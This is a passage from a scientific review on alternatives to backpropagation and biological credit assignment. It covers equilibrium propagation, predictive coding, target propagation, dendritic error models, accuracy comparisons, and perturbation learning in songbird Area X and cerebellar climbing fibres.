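The neurons do the same kind of computation in both phases, so the network needs no separate circuit for errors. However, it must settle twice, and each synapse must store the first product until the second is available. The connections must also be symmetric. Suppose the connection from y back to h had a strength of −0.5. A nudge that raised the output would then lower the hidden neuron's activity, and the rule would reduce w₁, although a larger w₁ would raise the output. This case is realistic because an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron that connect to each other always have weights of opposite sign. Montanari and colleagues note that a network with asymmetric weights may have no energy function at all.

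*Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction that works for any weights. During the nudged phase, each neuron receives an extra input that depends on how far its neighbours have moved from their free state and on the difference between the weights in the two directions. The disturbance then spreads as if each connection had the strength of the one running the opposite way, which gives the exact gradient for small nudges. In tests on image tasks including CIFAR-10, the corrected rule learned faster and more accurately than the uncorrected one. In a purely feedforward network, the corrected rule trained every layer, while the uncorrected rule could train only the last and performed poorly. The paper describes the correction as local because it involves only connected neurons, but it still requires weight transport,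 since a synapse would have to use the strength of the connection in the opposite direction.

### Neurons that hold prediction errors

In predictive coding, the network predicts each neuron's activity, and a separate error neuron signals the difference between the predicted and actual activity. In most theories of the cortex, higher areas predict the activity of lower ones. For classification, the predictions run the other way, from the image towards the label, so that the network computes the same answers as an ordinary layered network.

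The energy is half the sum of all the squared prediction errors. Learning takes four steps:

1. The input passes forward, and every neuron takes its predicted value, so all the errors are zero.
2. The teacher fixes or nudges the output, which creates an error there.
3. The other neurons adjust their activities to reduce the total squared error, which spreads the output's error over the earlier layers.
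4. Each weight changes by η × (error of the receiving neuron) × (activity of the sending neuron), times the slope of the receiver's function.

In the small network that illustrated backpropagation, A and B had activities of 1 and 2, and their weights to the output were 2 and −0.5. The output was 1 but should have been 3. If we fix the output at 3 and let A and B settle, A rises to 1.76 and B falls to 1.81. The remaining errors are 0.76 for A, −0.19 for B and 0.38 for the output. These errors are proportional to the exact slopes of −4, +1 and −2, but have opposite signs because the errors point towards lower loss.

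The match is incomplete because A and B no longer have the activities that produced the mistake. The changes to their outgoing weights are therefore almost equal, while backpropagation would change B's weight twice as much as A's. With a small nudge, such as β = 0.01, A and B hardly move, and dividing the errors by β gives 3.80, −0.95 and 1.90. As β shrinks, these values approach 4, −1 and 2, and the weight changes approach those of backpropagation.

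An advantage of predictive coding over ordinary equilibrium propagation is that synapses don't have to store the free state. All the errors are zero before the nudge, so the free state contributes nothing to the weight change. But predictive coding needs extra wiring. In the basic circuit, which Whittington and Bogacz proposed in 2017, every neuron needs its own error neuron. A's connection to the output's error neuron has a strength of 2, and the connection back must have the same strength. The Kolen–Pollack method could in principle keep the two equal.

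### Giving each layer a target

Target propagation sends each layer a target activity instead of an error. For each layer, the network learns an approximate inverse of the forward function, which estimates the activity in the layer below that would produce a given activity above. The desired output passes down through these inverses to set the targets, and each layer changes its weights to bring its activity closer to its target. *Multiplicative learning from observation-prediction ratios* (2025) notes that mistakes in the learned inverses build up from layer to layer.

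A single connection is enough to see the problem. Suppose a hidden neuron has an activity of 1 and a weight of 2 to the next neuron, which therefore has an activity of 2. The correct inverse multiplies by 0.5, but the network has learned to multiply by 0.4. If the upper neuron is already at its target, the inverse still gives the hidden neuron a target of 0.8 and makes it change for no reason. Difference target propagation corrects for this with

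target below = activity below + g(target above) − g(activity above)

where g is the learned inverse. With no error above, the last two terms cancel and the hidden neuron stays at 1. If the target above is 2.5, its own target becomes 1 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 1.2, close to the correct value of 1.25.

The method avoids weight transport because it learns the inverse separately, by training it to reconstruct the activity of the layer below. But according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), the method adds a lot of complexity and still needs separate forward and backward phases. It has particular difficulty at the top of the network, where ten class labels contain too little information to reconstruct hundreds of hidden activities. The original version instead took the target for the last hidden layer from the gradient, according to *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated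 Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov et al., 2018).

Even with perfect inverses, target propagation does not follow the gradient. Backpropagation multiplies an error by the forward weight, so a neuron with a large outgoing weight gets a large correction. Target propagation divides the error by that weight, because a small change in that neuron is enough to fix the output. This resembles the Gauss–Newton method, which takes the steepness of the problem into account and can learn in far fewer steps. *Trust Your Targets* (Castiglione, Buckley and Simpson, 2026) shows that earlier proofs of this link relied on narrow assumptions: infinitesimal steps, squared losses, perfectly invertible layers, changes in one layer at a time and a single training example. A layer can always reach its target for a single example, but when the same weights have to fit many examples, it can't reach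 every target exactly.

Castiglione and colleagues work out which compromise reduces the loss best and solve for it in every layer at once. On MNIST, their method reached 5% error after about four rounds, but each round takes as much computation as 201 backward passes. The total was equivalent to about 740 backward passes, compared with 7,300 for a standard form of gradient descent and 470 for an established method that also uses curvature. Its final error was 1.9%, the same as gradient descent's, while simpler ways of fitting the targets ended between 5% and 9%. The result supports the theory behind target propagation more than its biological plausibility, because the method uses the forward weights to calculate exactly how each layer affects the output.

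A different remedy is to train the feedback so that its targets reproduce the corrections of backpropagation. *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets* (2022) did this and achieved much better results on images. However, the method requires further training of the feedback and gives up the possible speed advantage of Gauss–Newton targets.

### Feedback on a separate branch

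Pyramidal cells, the most common excitatory neurons in the cortex, have two sets of dendrites. The basal dendrites branch out near the cell body, while the apical dendrite extends away from it and branches at its far end. In dendritic models, the basal dendrites receive forward input and the apical dendrite receives feedback, so one cell can hold both signals without mixing them.

In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) built a network of such neurons that learned to classify images better than a single-layer network. Each neuron still worked in two phases, one driven by forward input and one by feedback, and its error was the difference between them, so no single compartment contained the error at any moment.

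In 2018, João Sacramento and others removed the phases by adding inhibitory neurons. von Hünerbein and colleagues describe how the circuit works:

1. Without a teacher, pyramidal cells in the higher area send their activity down to the apical dendrites of the lower area.
2. Inhibitory neurons in the lower area learn to copy that activity, and their synapses learn to cancel it in the apical dendrites.
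3. A teacher nudges the output. The feedback changes, but the inhibitory neurons still signal the old prediction, so a voltage remains in the apical dendrites.
4. This voltage shifts the cell's firing, and the forward synapses change in proportion to the difference between the firing and what the basal dendrites alone would have produced.

We can try this on neurons A and B, ignoring Dale's law. The output and its inhibitory copy are both 1. If A's feedback weight is 2, its apical dendrite receives 2 × 1 from above and −2 × 1 from inhibition, which sum to zero. When the teacher nudges the output to 1.2, the sum becomes 2.4 − 2 = 0.4. For B, which has a feedback weight of −0.5, the sum becomes −0.1. These values have the opposite signs to the slopes that backpropagation would compute, and are a tenth of the size because the output has moved a tenth of the way to its target of 3.

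The voltages are correct only if the inhibition cancels the feedback closely, the nudge is small and the feedback weights match the forward ones. Von Hünerbein and colleagues consider the first condition hard to reconcile with biology, although a population of inhibitory cells could match the feedback collectively, without each cell matching a partner. They also say it is unclear whether the mechanism can carry useful errors across more than two areas. Another type of circuit avoids both this close matching and the one-to-one pairs of classical predictive coding. Its errors travel down through separate pyramidal cells to the apical dendrites of the cells that carry the prediction.

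In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) tested the inhibitory version under stricter conditions. Each of their two hidden layers had 500 excitatory neurons, 50 inhibitory neurons that targeted cell bodies and 50 that targeted dendrites, and every neuron obeyed Dale's law. When the connections onto the dendrite-targeting cells stayed random, the cells could not cancel the feedback, and the network classified MNIST digits poorly. Training these connections with a Hebbian rule was enough to fix this, while the inhibition of cell bodies needed no learning.

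They also found that fixed feedback weights did not work as they do in feedback alignment. The forward and feedback weights started only 45 degrees apart because all the weights between areas were positive, but their alignment got worse during training. It improved when the feedback synapses learned from the change in the upper neuron's firing after the nudge. These synapses have no direct access to the upper neuron's dendritic error, but the change in firing reflects it.

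The network could learn with several plasticity rules, including behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, which experimenters have measured in the hippocampus. In this rule, a long electrical event in the dendrite changes synapses that were active up to about 5 seconds earlier. It performed about as well as a rule designed to follow the gradient, although it sometimes changed weights in the opposite direction. A rule that used only the neuron's firing, with no trace of the error, did worse. The neurons never switch to a different kind of signal, but training still has two stages because the simulation kept each image still for 15 time steps before the nudge.

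### One signal per neuron or one per branch?

Most of these models treat the dendrites as two or three compartments, but real dendrites branch many times. Each branch affects the cell body differently, so exact credit assignment would give every branch its own error. Safaai, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment*, a paper from July, derived that error for a tree of branches with realistic electrical properties. The slope for a synapse is

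x · R · (E − V) × (path gain × error at the cell body)

The first part is local. In it, x is the input, R is the branch's electrical resistance, V is the branch's voltage, and E is the voltage the synapse pulls V towards. The path gain is the fraction of a small voltage change in the branch that reaches the cell body. If half of the change reaches the next branch and 40% of that reaches the cell body, the gain is 0.2, and an error of −2 at the cell body becomes −0.4 in the branch.

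Inhibition along the path reduces the gain. If an inhibitory synapse doubles a compartment's total conductance, it halves the effect of the synapses further out, and so halves their error. Safaai and colleagues had expected this kind of inhibition to help learning by making the gains more even. Results from three early networks supported this, but the effect did not replicate in five new ones, and the paper concludes that inhibition has no general advantage.

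The feedback mattered much more. In the main experiments, wherever a layer had more branches than teaching signals, all its branches received the same value. These networks scored 5 to 6 percentage points below backpropagation on MNIST, FashionMNIST and a version of MNIST with distracting backgrounds. Giving every neuron its own signal, shared by all its branches, raised MNIST accuracy by 6.4 points in networks with this inhibition and 5.6 points in networks without it. Accuracy improved in all 15 pairs of runs in both cases, closing most of the gap to backpropagation. Supplying the exact error for every branch improved accuracy little further.

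This is useful evidence on how detailed a teaching signal has to be. Sharing a single number among many neurons hurt learning, but one number per neuron worked almost as well as one per branch. However, the dendritic trees were small and regular (for example, three branches that each split into three), and the neurons did not spike. The simulation supplied the teaching signals, so the experiment doesn't show how a brain would produce them.

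The August 2026 review by von Hünerbein and colleagues concerns that step and sorts dendritic models by whether some part of the cell contains the error. In Sacramento's circuit, an electrode in the apical dendrite could measure the error. In other models, a synapse gets the error by comparing the cell body's activity with the dendrite's prediction, so no electrode could record it at a single location. If experimenters failed to record an error signal, that would therefore count against the first group but not the second.

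### Accuracy in matching networks

Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because the networks differ, so the fairest measure is the gap between each method's accuracy and that of backpropagation in the same network. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Rule | Network and task | Rule's accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding with small nudges (Kerjan and colleagues) | 5 layers, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
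| Same | 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Same | 10 layers, ImageNet | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Plain predictive coding (*Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026)) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 55.9 | 90.4 |
| Improved version from the same paper | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 74.2 | 90.4 |

The ImageNet result, from June 2026, is the first for predictive coding or equilibrium propagation on full-size ImageNet images. Kerjan and colleagues treated the predictive coding network as an energy-based network and trained it by equilibrium propagation, so the result applies to both methods. On CIFAR-100, nudging the outputs worked about as well as moving them directly towards the targets. On a harder task, ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels, nudging worked much better, mainly because it let them choose a loss suited to classification.

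The poor results with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network with shortcuts between layers, show that success depends heavily on the details. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) also found that standard predictive coding gets worse with depth, while modified versions matched backpropagation in a ten-layer network. Errors shrink as they spread back from the output, and in a deep network they can become too small for the computer's number format to represent. Nobody has yet shown predictive coding performing close to backpropagation on full-size ImageNet in a network much deeper than ten layers.

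Equilibrium propagation in networks with two-way connections has also improved. Scellier and Bengio had trained networks with one to three hidden layers on MNIST. In *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, Sankar Vinayak E P (2025) trained 13 layers on CIFAR-10 and reached 93.9% accuracy. This was about 3.5 points above the previous best and comparable to a similar layered network trained with backpropagation.

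Target propagation has no recent result at this scale. *Difference Target Propagation* (2014) reported 50.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 53.7% for backpropagation. The 2022 version with trained feedback reached 89.4% on CIFAR-10, and its top five predictions included the correct class for 60.5% of small ImageNet images. Both figures are within a percentage point of backpropagation's. Researchers have mostly tested dendritic models on digit recognition and other small tasks.

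At their best, these methods come much closer to backpropagation on ImageNet than the perturbation rules did, but most of these simulations send the error back through exact copies of the forward weights. They show that changes in activity can carry an accurate error through a deep network, but not whether the network could learn the return weights at the same time.

### Waiting for the error

One example gives every neuron its own slope, which is an advantage over scalar feedback. But the error takes time to spread through the network, and how long depends mainly on the network's depth. Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of settling steps was the number of layers, just enough for the nudge to reach the first layer. The ResNet-18 experiments used 96 steps. If each step took 10 milliseconds, ten layers would need a tenth of a second and 96 steps almost a second, and the image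 would have to stay still during that time.

The nudges must also be small for these methods to match backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues got good results with β between 0.0002 and 0.1. At the lower end, an output error of 1 pushes the output by only 0.0002, which a computer can measure but a noisy neuron probably could not. Deep feedback control, a method from 2021, sends a control signal from the output directly to every layer. A later version uses strong feedback to drive the network to the right answer, and the synapses change to make that feedback unnecessary. This version is more robust to noise, but it no longer follows the gradient of the original loss.

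The settling time may be easier to shorten. A neuron's voltage lags behind its input because its membrane takes time to charge. In a method called latent equilibrium, the neuron's output depends on

u + τ · (rate of change of u)

where u is the voltage and τ is the time the membrane takes to respond. Suppose the input jumps from 0 to 1 and τ is 10 milliseconds. After 10 milliseconds the voltage has reached only 0.63, but it is rising at 0.037 per millisecond, so the output is based on 0.63 + 0.37 = 1. The neuron responds as if it had already settled, and errors and predictions stay in step even when the input keeps changing.

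Removing the lag also removes the neuron's memory of earlier inputs, so the method can't learn tasks that depend on the past. A 2025 extension gives neurons different time constants for charging and for looking ahead. Some neurons then respond to what has just happened and others to what is about to happen, which lets the network approximate backpropagation through time without replaying its activity in reverse.

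## Do songbirds and the cerebellum learn by perturbation?

Most of the evidence for these rules comes from simulations. For a real brain to learn by perturbation, something must generate random variation, and some synapse must relate that variation to the result. The brain of a young songbird is the best place to look for both.

A juvenile male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor and then practises for about 50 days until his own song matches it. He doesn't need the tutor during this time, but he has to hear himself. Fiete (2003), in *Learning and coding in biological neural networks*, puts the number of practice songs at more than 100,000.

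### The song circuit

| Area | Role in singing | Possible role in perturbation learning |
|---|---|---|
| HVC (a name, not an abbreviation) | Neurons fire brief bursts at fixed moments in the song | Input activity |
| RA | Drives the motor neurons for the vocal and breathing muscles | Output |
| LMAN | Sends irregular activity to RA | Noise |
| Ventral tegmental area | Sends dopamine to Area X | Reward minus baseline |
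| Area X, part of the basal ganglia | Receives input from HVC, LMAN and the dopamine cells | Combines the three signals |

HVC connects directly to RA. *A neural circuit mechanism for regulating vocal variability during song learning* describes learning as connecting the timing cells in HVC to the right muscle-related cells in RA. A second route runs from HVC through Area X, the thalamus and LMAN to RA. Damage to this route severely impairs song learning in juveniles but has few short-term effects on adult song. In *A Novel Reinforcement of Birdsong Vocalization Learning* (1994), Doya and Sejnowski proposed that this route perturbs the song and estimates a gradient.

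In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) tested the first half of that idea by injecting LMAN with tetrodotoxin, which stops neurons from firing. When the young birds sang again, usually about an hour later, their songs had become highly repetitive. Across 25 syllables from six birds, the average variability score fell by 0.2 from 0.46. This removed 75% of the difference in variability between juvenile song and the song adult males direct at females, which is the most repetitive kind. The variability returned by the following day.

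LMAN's activity also looks like noise. In recordings from singing juveniles, the spike patterns of LMAN neurons across renditions of the same song had an average correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.90 for premotor neurons in adults. *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit* (2018) cites earlier work in which raising LMAN's activity made songs more variable. But Ölveczky and colleagues found that firing was weakly related to the song in 13 of the 17 LMAN neurons they identified as connecting to RA, which could mean that LMAN also pushes the song in a particular direction.

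### Birds that avoid a burst of noise

Andalman and Fee (2009), in *A basal ganglia-forebrain circuit in the songbird biases motor output*, found such a push. As a bird sang, they measured the pitch of one syllable and played white noise whenever the pitch was above a threshold. The threshold started each day in the middle of the syllable's usual range, so the bird could avoid the noise by singing the syllable lower. On other days they played the noise when the pitch was below the threshold. Over 80 days of training in five birds, the pitch moved by an average of 15.5 Hz a day in the direction that avoided the noise.

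After four hours of training, silencing LMAN with a toxin immediately moved the pitch back by an average of 16.3 Hz, and in 30 of 34 tests the bird triggered more noise. An infusion without the toxin had no significant effect. Pitch changes from earlier days remained even with LMAN silenced. The pitch that the birds sang without LMAN shifted by about as much as LMAN had biased it, about a day later.

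For example, a bird's pitch might rise from 600 Hz in the morning to 616 Hz by noon. Silencing LMAN at noon would return the pitch to about 600 Hz. If LMAN were silenced a day later instead, the pitch would stay near 616 Hz, because the direct route from HVC to RA would by then produce the change.

This rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which LMAN supplies unbiased noise and reward immediately changes the synapses from HVC to RA. If that version were correct, silencing LMAN would have reduced variability but left the morning's learning in place. The first changes seem to happen in the loop through Area X and LMAN, which then trains the motor pathway.

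A bird that merely dislikes white noise might also not be correcting a mistake. *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain* (2022) points out that birds can come to prefer a perch if noise plays while they stand on it, so they do not always find noise unpleasant. During singing, the noise probably acts at least partly as a vocal error.

The dopamine signal for these errors is also more selective than a reward broadcast to the whole brain. According to *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (2018), fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area connect to the song system, and these neurons signal vocal errors. Most of the others carry no information about song. A mistake in the song therefore need not disturb the synapses that control where the bird flies. As far as anyone knows, the feedback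 within the song system is still scalar, but that system is much smaller than the whole brain.

Birds need dopamine and Area X to learn changes to their song. Earlier work had shown that they cannot learn to avoid noise without intact dopamine signalling. Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, found that dopamine depletion also disrupts learning in birds that hear their own voices through headphones at a shifted pitch. In *Sensory substitution reveals a manipulation bias* (2020), deaf birds received visual feedback about their pitch, and none of the five with damage to Area X changed pitch more than deaf control birds did. These experiments support learning from reward in Area X, but they are only weak evidence for perturbation in particular, because many reward-based rules would need the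 same dopamine and brain area.

### Could a finch learn fast enough?

Fiete, Fee and Seung (2007), in *Model of birdsong learning based on gradient estimation by dynamic perturbation*, applied the rule for spiking neurons that Fiete and Seung had published the year before. In the model, LMAN is the "experimenter" that perturbs the learning neurons, and a critic compares the song with the bird's memory of its tutor's song. A synapse from HVC to RA changes only if it was active and reward follows. It strengthens if LMAN's input to the same RA neuron was above average at that moment, and weakens if it was below. The simulated bird learned in a reasonable time even though its reward was delayed, imprecisely timed and binary. The number of neurons in HVC and RA made little difference.

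An earlier version of the model, described in Fiete's 2003 thesis, had 800 HVC neurons, 200 RA neurons and two outputs, which controlled the pitch and loudness of a simple sound source. Its template was a recording of a real finch, and its copy was nearly complete after about 1,000 songs.

A finch has about 20,000 neurons in HVC and 8,000 in RA, but it uses only eight groups of muscles to sing. Many RA neurons drive each output, so the network can get their total right without making each neuron precise. In a linear version of the model, learning time therefore grew with the number of outputs and did not depend on the number of RA neurons. Fiete estimated that learning would take four times as long with eight outputs as with two, and expected a full-sized network to learn within 8,000 songs, less than a twelfth of the number a real finch practises.

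That margin is encouraging, but some of it comes from a favorable assumption in the thesis that the critic scores the song continuously and delivers each result after 45 milliseconds. Different HVC neurons are active at different moments, so the network can learn all parts of the song in parallel, and a longer song takes no more renditions to learn. If the critic gave one score at the end, variation in every other part of the song would interfere with the estimate for each moment, and learning would take longer. The model also places learning at the synapses from HVC to RA, which fits poorly with an experiment Andalman and Fee published two years later.

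### Spines and shafts in Area X

In 2011, Fee and Goldberg proposed a model that places the reward-driven learning in Area X. Most of the action is in its medium spiny neurons, which receive input from both HVC and LMAN. Learning works as follows:

1. At a given moment in the song, HVC activates its synapses on a medium spiny neuron.
2. An LMAN neuron happens to fire. It alters the song through RA and also sends a copy of its signal to Area X.
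3. Where the two signals meet on a dendrite, the active HVC synapses form an eligibility trace.
4. If the song then sounds better than expected, dopamine arrives and strengthens the synapses that have a trace.
5. In later songs, HVC excites the medium spiny neuron more at that moment. This makes the LMAN neuron more likely to fire again, by way of the thalamus.

In the model, the inputs from HVC and LMAN have different jobs. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also connect to different parts of the dendrite. Each HVC synapse needs its own trace, because its neighbours may be active at other moments in the song. A dendritic spine can keep that trace separate, because its narrow neck separates the chemistry in its head from the rest of the dendrite. The LMAN input sends every HVC synapse on the dendrite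 the same signal, which indicates that LMAN has just altered the song. A synapse on the dendrite's main shaft can spread that signal, because a voltage change in the shaft passes readily into nearby spines. The model therefore predicts that HVC synapses form preferentially on spines and LMAN synapses on shafts.

The researchers took blocks of tissue from Area X in two adult male zebra finches, cut them into thousands of layers, imaged them with an electron microscope, and reconstructed the neurons largely by computer. They could identify the axons by shape because HVC axons branch rarely, while LMAN axons end in a dense tangle. The table shows how each axon type's synaptic area was distributed across medium spiny neurons, in per cent.

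| Location | HVC | LMAN |
|---|---|---|
| Spines, larger dataset | 78.8 | 46.7 |
| Shafts, larger dataset | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| Spines, smaller dataset | 86.7 | 44.7 |

In the larger dataset, less than 3.3% of the area was anywhere else. The result did not depend on the automatic classification of axons. Among axons that people had classified by hand, the 53 from HVC had 84.0% of their area on spines and the 57 from LMAN had 46.5%. Synapse sizes also fit the model. On average, HVC synapses were larger than LMAN synapses on spines (0.21 against 0.15 square micrometres) and smaller on shafts (0.17 against 0.24).

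The difference between the two inputs is therefore well established, at least in these two birds, but it is only one of degree. LMAN divides its synaptic area almost equally between spines and shafts. HVC has about eight times as much synaptic area on these neurons as LMAN, so even on the shafts it has nearly three times as much. A voltage change in the shaft could often come from HVC and so provide no information about LMAN's input. Kornfeld and colleagues suggest that LMAN's synapses on spines may supply context, so that what the bird has just sung can influence what it sings next.

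### One shaft synapse or four spines

To test whether the location matters, Kornfeld and colleagues simulated a medium spiny neuron with the shape of one they had reconstructed. Each 50-millisecond trial represented five 10-millisecond notes. HVC fired four spikes during the first note. An LMAN neuron fired at random, with about a 20% chance per note, and the reward was highest if it fired 20 milliseconds into the trial.

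The coincidence detector was the NMDA receptor, a channel that lets calcium into the spine. Glutamate from HVC prepares the channel, but magnesium blocks it until the voltage rises. An LMAN spike on the shaft about 15 milliseconds after the HVC input raised the voltage in nearby spines enough to clear the block. If the calcium current passed a threshold, the HVC synapse changed by

Δw = η × (reward − predicted reward)

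With one LMAN synapse on the shaft, the LMAN neuron learned to fire at the rewarded time. When the researchers moved that synapse to the head of a spine, the voltage change faded as it passed through the spine's neck, too little calcium entered the neighbouring spines, and the neuron learned nothing. Learning required at least four LMAN synapses on spines. The shaft had a several-fold advantage across the realistic range of electrical resistance for these cells.

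The size of the advantage probably depends on the strength of the LMAN synapse. In the model, its maximum conductance is 400 times the initial fast conductance of an HVC synapse, although LMAN's shaft synapses in the images are only slightly larger than HVC's spine synapses. An input this strong drives the voltage in a spine head close to its limit, so much of its strength has little effect there. A weaker LMAN synapse might lose less of its effect if it were on a spine, but on the shaft it might be too weak to clear the magnesium block.

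The simulation also leaves out most of the credit assignment problem, because it contains a single LMAN neuron whose spikes always help if they come at the right time. It shows that a dendrite could detect the coincidence, which theories of perturbation usually assume, but not that thousands of LMAN neurons could learn a song together.

The trace records whether LMAN fired, without subtracting its average firing, so a wrong baseline would make the HVC synapses drift, as in other rules that don't subtract average activity. The simulation avoids this by keeping a separate prediction for each note. Real finches may do something similar. In *Songbird Ventral Basal Ganglia*, Chen, Puzerey and colleagues found neurons that encode song timing, error, predicted error, or the difference between error and predicted error. They propose that the ventral basal ganglia learn the prediction and that dopamine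 neurons pass the difference on to Area X.

### Perturbation at a distance

In ordinary node perturbation, the noise enters the same neuron whose synapses learn from it. In the songbird circuit, LMAN instead perturbs the song through RA, and a copy of the perturbation travels to the medium spiny neurons in Area X, where the synapses from HVC change. Kornfeld and colleagues call this variant "remote node-perturbation".

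This arrangement solves the earlier theory's problem of how a synapse could separate the noise from its neuron's other inputs. The noise arrives through its own axons, and often at its own kind of location. However, the loop must be wired correctly. A medium spiny neuron that receives a copy from one LMAN neuron must in turn influence that neuron, or at least others with a similar effect on the song. If it influenced an LMAN neuron with the opposite effect, learning would make the song worse. The simulation assumes a correct loop by connecting the medium spiny neuron directly to its LMAN neuron. The tissue blocks contain only Area X, so they cannot show whether real loops are wired this way.

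Kornfeld and colleagues consider their findings strong evidence for this kind of learning, but that seems to overstate what the images can show. The birds were more than 120 days old and had already learned their songs, and fixed tissue shows where synapses are but not what strengthened them. A direct test would activate HVC and LMAN inputs to the same dendrite, add dopamine afterwards, and measure whether the only HVC synapses to strengthen were those active just before the LMAN input. Still, Fee had predicted the preference for spines and shafts from the theory before anyone measured it, and the prediction could easily have been wrong.

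### A second job for climbing fibres

In her thesis, Fiete mentions the cerebellum as another place where a separate noise input might exist. The cerebellum helps control fast, coordinated movements and contains large neurons called Purkinje cells. Each receives input from a great many parallel fibres, which carry information about the movement and its context, and from a single climbing fibre. A Purkinje cell fires about 50 ordinary spikes a second, and about once a second its climbing fibre triggers a distinctive burst called a complex spike.

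According to the standard theory of Marr, Albus and Ito, the climbing fibre carries error signals. A complex spike weakens the parallel fibre synapses that were active about a tenth of a second earlier, and synapses that are active without a complex spike grow stronger. This learning rule works well for simple reflexes, in which a given error always needs the same correction. For example, if an image slips to the left across the retina, the eye muscles always need the same adjustment.

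Bouvier, Aljadeff and colleagues (2018), in *Cerebellar learning using perturbations*, argue that the standard cerebellar learning rule cannot work for complex movements, such as those of the hands, unless something has already solved the credit assignment problem. Two Purkinje cells might receive the same inputs and the same error signal but need opposite changes. In their simulations, when the signal was the total size of the error, firing rates went to their limits and the error grew. When the signal was the average signed error, the rule corrected the group's average output but left the individual cells wrong.

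One proposal is that climbing fibres both perturb the movement and signal the resulting error. Climbing fibres fire irregularly even without an error. A spontaneous complex spike in a small group of Purkinje cells briefly raises their firing and slightly alters the movement. If this makes the error larger than usual, a second complex spike follows about a tenth of a second later. Parallel fibre synapses that were active during the first complex spike weaken if the second one arrives and strengthen if it does not. Other synapses do not change.

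One of these predictions is the opposite of the standard theory's, and two others are that nothing will change where earlier experiments found a change. Bouvier and colleagues tested the predictions in slices of cerebellum from adult mice, repeating each pattern 300 times. The table gives the synaptic response afterwards as a percentage of its original strength, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

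| Parallel fibre input with | Standard theory | Perturbation theory | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complex spike nearby | Stronger | No change | 97 (78–116) |
| A complex spike at the same time | Weaker | Stronger | 140 (126–172) |
| A complex spike 0.1 seconds later | Weaker | No change | 98 (79–124) |
| Both complex spikes | Weaker | Weaker | 53 (45–63) |

All four results agree with the perturbation theory. Delivering all six climbing fibre pulses from the last row at once, together with the parallel fibre input, left the synapses slightly stronger on average, so the order of the spikes mattered as well as their number. But each row comes from only 10 to 18 cells, the researchers knew which pattern they were testing, and the two "no change" results are compatible with changes of about 20% in either direction.

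Experimental conditions may explain why earlier studies got such different results. Bouvier and colleagues used less calcium in the fluid around the slices, left inhibition intact, and stimulated scattered fibres instead of a compact bundle, which probably reduced the calcium inside the Purkinje cells. In these cells, high calcium tends to weaken synapses and moderate calcium to strengthen them, so the same pattern of spikes could have opposite effects. Bouvier and colleagues argue that their conditions are closer to those in a living animal. Several experiments in living animals support the standard theory, but they used strong stimulation that may have raised calcium above its usual level. The slice results are good evidence that the perturbation rule is possible, but they don't settle which rule operates during normal movement.

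### An error signal with a moving baseline

The second complex spike has to signal whether the error got worse, so the circuit needs a baseline. Bouvier and colleagues place it in the inferior olive, the part of the brainstem where climbing fibres begin. Error signals excite the olive, while cells in the cerebellum inhibit it. The inhibition strengthens a little with each error spike and weakens a little with each movement without one. It therefore tracks the usual error for that movement, and an error spike occurs only when the error exceeds that level.

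In a simulation, a single error value per movement trained the firing rates of 40 output neurons over 10 time steps, or 400 rates in total. The error fell about tenfold over roughly 50,000 repetitions. A person who walks 10,000 steps a day repeats a step that often in five days, but few people will ever practise a tennis serve 50,000 times. The network learned two movements in parallel, and neither improved until the inhibition matched that movement's average error.

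The rule's limited precision has a simple cause. A complex spike always pushes firing upwards, so the rule compares the normal rate with a higher one. Suppose the target is 50 spikes a second and a perturbation adds 2. The cell settles at 49, where the perturbed rate of 51 is equally wrong, and further perturbations give no reason to move. In general, the remaining error is about

A(1 + q)/2

where A is the size of the perturbation and q measures how strongly the same perturbation disturbs the inhibition that serves as the baseline. If q is 1 or more, the perturbation disturbs the estimate of the error at least as much as the error itself, and the cell does not settle near its target.

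Bouvier and colleagues simulated a neuron with 1,000 inputs to find out how many movements one cell could store. The neuron had to learn a separate firing rate for each input pattern. In theory, such a neuron can learn at most about 391 patterns exactly, whatever rule it uses. The perturbation rule came close to this limit, although its own perturbations always left a small error. A rule given the size and direction of every error had the same capacity, but it learned faster and left no error.

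The adjustable inhibition is the least certain part of the theory. Bouvier and colleagues assume that learning changes the synapses on the cerebellar cells that inhibit the olive. Nobody had reported such changes there when they wrote, although similar changes do occur in neighbouring cells. Their exploratory experiments on another possible site, in the olive itself, were unsuccessful.

### What climbing fibres report

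Recordings from animals are a greater problem for the theory. During eye movements, an error in one direction can increase climbing fibre activity, and an error in the opposite direction can reduce it below its resting level. Such a signal already indicates the direction of the correction, which makes trial and error unnecessary. The theory also requires small movements to follow spontaneous complex spikes. Researchers looked for these in another eye movement experiment and found none, although the movements may have been too small to detect.

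Bouvier and colleagues reply that eye movements are a simple, fixed task for which the standard rule is sufficient, and that other parts of the cerebellum may use perturbation. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because most of the best data come from eye movements and reflexes.

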